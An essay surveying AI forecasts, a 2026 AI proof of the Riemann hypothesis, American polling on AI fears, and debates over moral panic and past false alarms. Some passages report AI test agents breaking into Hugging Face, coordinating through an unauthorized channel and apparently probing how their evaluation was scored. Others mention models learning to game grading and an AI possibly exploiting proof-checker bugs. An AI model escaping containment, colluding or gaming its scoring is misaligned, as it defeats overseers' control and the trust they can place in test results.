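In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had done much to revive neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Both periods are now over. Programs can match specialists at reading some kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors. American hospitals were short of radiologists in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had been thinking only of reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

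That is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but not of the advice. Radiologists take about a decade to train, so if medical schools had followed it in 2016, the shortage would now be getting worse.

In a survey the same year, other experts forecast when AI would reach a long list of milestones. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Shuffling the experts' dates at random among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31, which was slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But text generation and coding advanced faster than they had predicted, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

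Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blamed the field's repeated booms and disappointments partly on how little anyone understands intelligence. She listed self-driving cars, conversational companions and housekeeping robots as inventions that had proved harder than expected. Five years later, driverless taxis operate in several American cities and millions of people chat with AI companions, but housekeeping robots have still not arrived.

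### The Riemann hypothesis and the claims it overtook

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. If each whole number *x* above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, which is 129 fewer. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that for numbers up to *n* this error never grows much faster than the square root of *n*, which for a million is 1,000.

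Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Earlier in the year, after a result on a related question, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had reported that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that another guest at a dinner on 19 November asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure. Forecasters had put the date at 2035 only a week before, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

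Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Aaronson pointed out that bugs in Lean had once allowed a proof that 0 = 1, and that a determined AI could exploit such a bug. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) dealt with that worry. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the Riemann hypothesis and not just a similar statement. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

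Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to giving AI all the credit. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided the work for months, and Marcus argued that artificial general intelligence would not have needed a guide. He is right that one proof does not amount to general intelligence. But Simon and Newell had promised only that a computer would "discover" a theorem, and the main objection by that standard is that Riemann had already stated this one.

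The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and learn from, which 17 million lines of code are not. Mathematicians want to understand the code, and Aaronson expects that to take them years. Whether or not the code counts as a proof, it establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which no human argument had done in 167 years.

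It was also one of many such results. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. Its model proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company spent at least $15 million on computing, and mathematicians disputed how much credit belonged to the people whose work it had built on. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) describes 372 more results that OpenAI released on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem about the limits of approximation. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the problem for years. She could hardly read the paper without help from AI, but found in it "a completely new bizarre code". *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture by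 Leslie Valiant that had been open since the 1970s.

Results like these contradict several claims about what AI could never do. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists reasons people give for not worrying about AI. Yampolskiy criticises the sceptics and compares some of them to climate change deniers, but his list is useful. One reason is that AI cannot generate novel plans, which is hard to maintain about a system that invents new mathematical constructions. Another is that superintelligent machines are hundreds or thousands of years away. Nobody has built one, so that claim could still be true, but forecasters who were wrong by nine years about a single theorem have little reason for such confidence.

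Critics in 2021 also called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string likely words together without understanding them. The proofs do not settle whether the models understand anything, but they show that a lack of understanding, if there is one, would not rule out a model solving a hard problem.

Progress outside mathematics is less spectacular but affects more people. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. But AI has not taken over household chores, and Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher even though he believes that AI's takeoff has already begun.

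### Late promises and unfulfilled ones

| Promise | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that see, talk and write (US Navy, 1958) | None | Fulfilled |
| A conscious computer (US Navy, 1958) | None | Nobody has shown one |
| World chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 1968 | Fulfilled in 1997 |
| An important new theorem (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 1968 | Fulfilled in 1996 or 2026, depending on what counts as important |
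| Music of considerable aesthetic value (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 1968 | Critics disagree |
| Any work a man can do (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | Unfulfilled |
| An ultraintelligent machine (Good, 1962) | 1978 | Unfulfilled |
| AI "substantially solved" (Minsky, 1967) | About 1997 | Unfulfilled then, arguable now |
| Better than radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Fulfilled for some images, not for the job |

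Much of what researchers promised was possible, but it took longer than they predicted. Sceptics who treated the missed deadlines as proof that machines would never do these things made the same mistake as the newspapers that gave up on flight because Langley had crashed. Still, the wrong dates probably lost neural networks some of the support they deserved in the 1970s, and they wasted investors' money in the 1980s.

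Some of the unfulfilled promises, though, may never be kept. A promise with no deadline can never be said to have failed, and there is no way to tell in advance whether a conscious computer is achievable, as a chess champion was, or impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. The successes so far are mostly in work where a machine can practise a great deal and have its answers checked. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", but much of what people do for a living is harder to test than a proof.

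### When the machines can do it

The Riemann proof was too long for anyone to read, but people could trust it because computers had checked every step. Max Tegmark's plan for safe AI tools depends on the same kind of check. Most of what AI agents do in the world has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so people have to control the system itself.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and other sceptics said they would start to worry about an AI takeover once AI solved one of the great mathematical problems, and once AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites. He thinks both have now happened, and that he was wrong and Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

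The second sign appeared in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skill broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after communicating through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

Driverless cars raise the problem of control in a more ordinary form. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Yet over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury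 than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported that month.

An average over millions of miles reflects mostly ordinary driving, so it cannot show how the cars will behave at an unusual roadblock. Because the cars share software, the whole fleet may misunderstand a closure wherever the same signs appear, whereas a human driver's mistake is limited to that driver. Shared software also means that one correction can reach every car. In the meantime, Waymo was able to take all its cars off the freeway at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

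## What the public fears from AI today

In late September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults what they thought of the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast, 8% said it was too slow, and about a quarter said it was right. The center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

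The answer had been much the same before the break-in. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of 5,119 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in February said AI was advancing too quickly. The comparison is rough because Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. Worry about the pace had grown by mid-October, when Pew surveyed 5,273 adults, according to *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026).

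### How many people are worried

Survey results depend heavily on the answers people can choose from, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that recruited people at random. It excludes polls that anyone can sign up to join.

Three of the five surveys show how much the wording matters. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives responses to a question about whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives responses to a similar question about people's daily lives.

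| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

Gallup and Quinnipiac asked nearly the same question within two months of each other, but Gallup found 9% of Americans positive about AI and Quinnipiac found 34%. The gap probably comes from the answer options rather than a change in opinion. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and about half did, while Quinnipiac made them choose a side. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so that finding is solid, but the exact size of each group is uncertain.

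Americans with strong views on AI mostly think it is bad for society. In an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 17% called its effect on society "extremely bad" and 2% called it "extremely good", Roser reports.

People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. For their own lives, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

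Few people who worry about AI want to end it altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The poll also found 86% support for requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

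### Jobs, relationships, misuse and extinction

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share at 71%, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expect more jobs. Gallup asked about the next 10 years and got a higher figure, 79%. The answer options may explain the difference, since 14% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Pew's longer period is unlikely to explain it, because people who expect fewer jobs in 10 years will usually expect fewer in 20 as well.

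People can make these forecasts about the country without fearing for their own jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, makes the same kind of forecast and also fears for his own job. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay & Sanders, 2026), he says he can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. National unemployment figures do not show such job losses so far.

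Relationships are another common worry. *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026) reports that people in Pew's October survey were especially wary of AI when it came to human relationships and the news. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026), 47% expect AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% expect it to improve it. The same people were generally open to AI doing medical tasks, including diagnosis, as long as a human reviewed the work.

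Yet few people think chatbots have damaged their own relationships. In February, 7% of adults told Pew that using chatbots hurt their relationships, and 6% said it helped. Since about half of adults use chatbots, the 7% is roughly one user in seven. Only 4% of adults used them for companionship, so the outcome people fear, a machine replacing a friend, was still rare. Self-reports may miss some harm, because people who have drifted away from friends may not connect this with a chatbot.

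The most alarming figure of 2026 comes from Quinnipiac's September poll, which asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably true, but the question doesn't measure how large they think the risk is. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, and the words "could potentially" cover even a remote possibility.

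The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked people which of two dangers worried them more. Human beings using AI to harm humanity was the choice of 52%, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Like Russell, and unlike most film-makers, most people therefore seem to fear the owner of the machine more than the machine itself.

People can also care about several dangers at once. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. In the 2025 study of AI fears and hopes, Americans answering in their own words mentioned lost jobs far more often than uncontrollable AI. People will naturally bring up extinction more when a pollster names it.

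Some of the fastest-growing worries have little to do with replacement. Park reports sharp rises in the share of Americans who expect AI to harm the environment and schools, and young adults account for much of the increase. In February, 71% of adults thought AI would make their personal information less secure.

### How opinion has changed

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, had people rate paragraphs about AI published in the *New York Times* over 30 years, starting in 1986. Optimistic paragraphs consistently outnumbered pessimistic ones, although worries about losing control of AI and about its effect on work became more common towards the end of that period. Newspaper coverage is only an indirect guide to what readers thought.

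In the British survey that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal published in 2019, the idea of AI as a perfect friend worried more people than it excited. The questions described imagined futures, so the results are not directly comparable with those of later American surveys, but they suggest that people were uneasy about artificial friends before ChatGPT.

Pew has the best continuous record because it has asked the same kind of sample nearly the same question since 2021. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. It reached 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Over the whole period, the share who were mainly excited fell from 18% to 9%. In Gallup's polls, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

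On the broadest question, public opinion of AI worsened mostly in 2023, but Pew last asked that question in June, before the events at Hugging Face.

Although the total held steady, concern also moved in opposite directions by age. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Work might explain the worry among young adults. The share of them expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, and people their age are the ones having trouble getting a first job in the occupations most exposed to AI. Unfamiliarity does not explain their worry, because they use chatbots more than older adults do.

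Concern about AI has also begun to divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. YouGov draws on volunteers, the kind of sample Roser left out, but the AP-NORC poll also found a partisan gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thinking AI was developing too quickly.

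Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of AI news, so new evidence alone cannot explain why only one group became more afraid. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and some of his supporters and opponents have presumably formed their views in response to his. Public fear is therefore a poor measure of the danger, whether that fear is high or low.

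Differences between countries are larger still. For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew asked its question in 25 countries in 2025. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% in South Korea. The median across countries was 34%. People in all these countries can use much the same chatbots, so the threefold difference must come largely from something else, perhaps how much they trust their governments and companies to manage AI. 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll from early 2026 in which 63% of American adults said products and services using AI made them nervous.

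### Warnings from people who build AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the most capable systems.

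A second statement, in October 2025, went further. In it, the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark heads, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, Tegmark describes superintelligence as "a new robot species" rather than a technology like the internet. He points out that in a zoo the tigers are in the cages and the cleverer species is outside. He says that even if his young son's generation escaped extinction, he would not want them to become "economically obsolete". His fears include all three kinds of replacement.

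Tegmark's zoo resembles Samuel Butler's joke of 1863, that people would become to machines what dogs and horses are to people. But people can design and test these machines in advance, whereas tigers had no such chance with human beings. Tegmark would presumably agree, since he thinks people should work on safeguards now, before anyone has built a superintelligence. Asked whether people could simply unplug one, he answers that nobody can unplug a heat-seeking missile. But a missile follows the purpose of whoever fired it, so his example fits the fear of misuse better than the fear that machines will escape human control.

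The warnings became more urgent in November 2026. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, he argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Christiano's forecast has a date, unlike Turing's, but it will still be hard to judge, because if no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, the risk may have been low, or it may have been high and people were lucky or careful.

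That month, Public Citizen and other non-profit organizations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

A lawsuit like this would have been impossible in most of the older cases, because the people who gave the warnings did not make the machines. The Yorkshire croppers did not build the shearing frames, and Čapek did not run a factory. Daedalus and Norbert Wiener are closer matches, since Daedalus made the wings he warned his son about, and Wiener's research had helped to make automatic machines possible.

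It is odd to warn that a product may kill everyone and keep making it. Tegmark says that the heads of the big AI companies, whom he has known for years, usually tell him privately that superintelligence is more or less inevitable and "so dangerous that only I can do it safely". A person could sincerely believe this, but every company can say the same. Each one that acts on it speeds up the race that the others give as their reason for building.

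Ortutay and Sanders report that some leaders of AI companies have gone beyond warnings and called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may still believe the warnings, because an admission against the speaker's own interest is easier to believe than a promise.

### The charge of moral panic

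Some critics doubt that the warnings are against the companies' interest. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, accept that people have good reasons to be angry about AI, such as the strain data centres put on electricity and water supplies. But they regard much of the alarm as a moral panic, public outrage far out of proportion to the harm a supposed threat does. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, the press exaggerates a minor incident, respected figures condemn some group of outsiders, experts propose remedies, and the resulting controls outlast the scare.

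Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic over AI departs from this pattern because the alarm comes from the industry and is directed at an imaginary all-powerful machine instead of a group of people. They argue that this suits the companies, because saying a product could end civilization advertises its power. Fear can also lead to licensing rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot, although Luccioni and LaCroix concede that this depends on how governments design the rules. Meanwhile, the public argues about hypothetical machines and neglects pollution, surveillance and the copying of other people's work.

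They also argue that talk of "autonomous" agents lets companies escape blame. In their view, people came to see the breach of Hugging Face as an unpredictable quirk of the agents, when they should have seen it as a security failure by OpenAI. This is a fair complaint, because a company that tests a dangerous system is responsible for containing it, even if the system surprises its engineers. But the agents' behaviour is no less worrying, since a containment failure matters more when the system is trying to escape.

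Critics who call the fear of AI a "moral panic" assume what the two sides dispute. If outrage counts as panic only when it exceeds the harm, they have to know how much harm AI will do, and nobody does yet. A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false either. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from warnings about fire, but the danger is real. Some of those who warn about AI also lack that motive. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Public Citizen does not sell AI.

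Luccioni and LaCroix are more convincing about the word "AI", which covers small programs that help to model the climate, chatbots, and machines that do not exist. A claim about one of these may not apply to the others. Pew included a short definition of AI in its 2021 question but has since dropped it. A person who tells Gallup that AI does more harm than good may be thinking of school essays, a noisy data centre or the Terminator, and the 39% figure combines all these concerns.

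Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

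This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed supply of worry. Pew's October survey is consistent with it, since concern about the environment rose in the same year as concern about the pace of AI. The experiments are less useful against the charge that worries compete for the attention of institutions. A legislature has a limited number of days for debate and a newspaper has one front page, and a few headlines in an online survey cannot show how that time and space are divided.

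### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a calmer criticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and with people in charge.

They separate three steps: inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. Invention can be very fast, but adoption is slow because firms have to reorganize their work, and regulators and customers are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to learn to lay out their buildings differently. On this view, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence only about invention.

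Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. A clever program gains power over a bank or an electricity grid only if somebody connects it, so they expect people to keep control by familiar means, such as limiting a system's access, monitoring it and requiring human approval. They think much future work will be this kind of supervision. They consider a catastrophe caused by an AI system's own aims too speculative to base policy on. They also think restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies is itself dangerous because it concentrates power, and they would rather strengthen society's defences against accidents and misuse.

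The evidence on adoption partly supports the view that AI will spread slowly. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose quickly, from about a third in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, but only 24% used them every day. Fear for jobs would still be reasonable if adoption were slow. The croppers lost their trade over about ten years in a country whose economy was changing slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of control is harder to reconcile with the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had connected them to. They could answer that the remedy is still better ordinary security, and that industries learn to provide it from public failures. They also expect businesses to avoid poorly controlled AI because its mistakes cost money. Their disagreement with Hinton and Christiano is over whether people will improve such controls at least as fast as companies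 improve the systems. Slow adoption by banks and hospitals would help less if the danger came from inside the laboratories, which use their own inventions immediately.

### Whether films and novels shape opinion

Journalists often blame *The Terminator* for the fear of AI, and a few researchers have studied whether fiction has this effect. For *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen many films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. The link was stronger when the researchers reminded them of the films before asking for their opinion.

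Young and Carpenter chose who received the reminder but not who had seen the films, and science fiction fans may differ from other people in ways that also affect their views on weapons. The reminder probably brought existing feelings to mind rather than creating new ones.

Stories can also make people less afraid. Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, gave some of their 75 participants a short story to read before they met a humanlike robot. Those who read it found the robot less eerie than the others did. The story gave the robot a role and a purpose, which may be why it helped. The sample was small, and a kindly story about one robot is very different from a film about a war with machines.

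A later American study, *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader et al., 2022), asked people how realistic they found AI on the screen. Those who thought it realistic were more likely to imagine AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot, and less likely to imagine it taking jobs or spying on people. Because this was a survey, the influence could run the other way, and people who already expect an uprising may find the films more believable. But the result fits the idea that fiction affects which danger people picture more than how much they worry, though this doesn't settle whether fears that come from films are less likely to be correct.

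The timing of Pew's results also supports this. Films about murderous machines had been popular for decades by December 2022, when 38% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI. The share rose by 14 points in the next eight months, as millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time and the heads of chatbot companies signed a statement about extinction.

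## How many past warnings were false alarms

People who think the fear of AI is exaggerated often point out that earlier generations feared novels, bicycles and the telephone. Part of their argument is that if most past warnings about new technologies were wrong, the next one probably is too. Several people have collected old warnings to find out how many were wrong. Their answers range from nearly all to hardly any, mainly because they chose their cases differently.

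### Collections of failed fears

Pessimists Archive collects old newspaper clippings that warn about technologies such as electricity, lifts and the radio. Jason Feifer (2018), the host of its podcast, spent years reading such warnings about "dozens of innovations now taken for granted". He accepted that today's fears might be justified, but thought the track record of technological fear-mongering "is not strong".

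He looked at innovations people now take for granted, which makes past warnings seem wrong more often than they were. Suppose people warned about 100 technologies, 30 of the warnings were right, and governments then banned 25 of those 30 dangerous technologies. Someone who later looked only at the 75 still in use would find that 70 of the warnings about them were mistaken. The warnings would seem to have been wrong 93% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. Picking the funniest clippings makes the bias worse, because warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos, aren't funny.

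Pessimists Archive openly promotes looking back at old fears as the best antidote to new ones, and its supporters fund it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". But some readers treat it as a fair sample of past warnings. The site reprints an endorsement from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who wonders whether statements about AI and human extinction will end up there too.

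Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) offers leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon as counterexamples, since both sold extremely well and did great harm. It suggests that someone could just as easily fill an "Optimists' Archive" with rosy predictions. Its other arguments are weaker. It defends scepticism about new ideas partly by noting that 90% of start-ups fail, but a failed start-up has usually lost its investors' money without harming the public. It also dismisses historical analogies altogether, which would rule out its own examples.

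One of the oldest cases comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian god who invents writing and a king who objects that it "will create forgetfulness in the learners' souls". *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, a psychology paper, uses the passage to illustrate how people blame the decline of the young on whatever is new at the time. Hardly anyone now complains about writing. The king was partly right, because people who can look things up have less reason to memorize them, but most of us think the benefits of writing outweigh that loss.

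### Why panics over new media repeat

Many of the fears in these collections are about children and entertainment. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared them to chronic alcoholics, whereas many parents today would be happy for their children to listen to a radio play.

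Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, explains why such episodes keep recurring. Sisyphus, in Greek myth, must push a boulder up a hill for ever because it always rolls back down. Her cycle has four stages:

1. A new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and the public links it to some existing problem, such as violence or depression.
2. Politicians gain attention by sharing the concern, but leave scientists to find the answer.
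3. The scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the technology harms children as a whole.
4. Before they have worked out which children it affects and how, another technology arrives and everyone starts worrying about that instead.

Comic books went through much of this cycle in the 1950s. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about restrictions on their content. Youth violence continued, and later critics blamed television, then video games.

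In Orben's account, a panic usually ends because people lose interest, not because research has shown the technology to be safe, so a forgotten fear may still have been justified. Orben also expects that someone will eventually invent a technology that really does cause the kind of harm people feared, and she worries that slow research will identify it only after people depend on it.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

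A more systematic count of false alarms comes from health and environmental regulation. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined a common objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a suspected danger before scientists have proved it. Critics say the principle leads to rules against harmless things.

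Two of the researchers, Hansen and Tickner, later described the work in more detail in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The team searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They ended up with 88 alleged false alarms, most from a handful of books. For each one, they consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews and, if there were no reviews, individual studies.

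They accepted a case as a *regulatory false positive* only if it met two conditions:

- regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it;
- later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose the risk they had suspected.

The list divides as follows.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
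| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

In cases with "too narrow a definition of risk", the critics dismissed one danger and overlooked others. Defenders of nuclear power, for example, discussed accidents and leaks but not radioactive waste. In a "risk-risk trade-off", removing one danger would create another. Nitrites can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. American regulators cut the amount of nitrite in bacon instead of banning nitrite, which seems sensible rather than hysterical.

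The most expensive of the four false positives began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, and roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government halted the programme in December, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until the flu reappeared, which would have avoided these injuries, but the official in charge thought distribution would then take too long.

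The other three false alarms did less damage. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the crop again. The fungus returned but did far less harm. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind those cancers does not seem to operate in people. After animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young, American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, for about twenty years. Later reviews found the food safe to eat.

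Swine flu and corn blight are natural diseases, so only two of the 88 cases are accepted false alarms about a technology. In both, people had alternatives, such as other sweeteners and better hygiene in food factories, which limited the harm from the mistake.

### How far the result can move

In his reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) praised the idea of the study but objected that the team had called many uncertain risks "real". For example, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and ambiguous statistical links as proof of cause and effect. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by these criteria.

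If Cox were right about all 28 "real" risks, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 32, or from 5% of the list to 36%. But the 28 include lung cancer from second-hand smoke, global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, so he can't be right about all of them. If he were right about half, the total would be 18, or 20%. If all 28 and the 32 undecided cases proved harmless, the total would be 64, or 73%.

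The definition also makes false positives hard to find. It is difficult to prove that a product does no harm, so a harmless one can stay among the undecided cases for decades. The study also leaves out alarms that never led to regulation, such as the warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no link, so that warning was false in the ordinary sense, and it did harm by leading some British parents not to vaccinate their children. But other omitted alarms were justified, such as those about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women before its maker withdrew it.

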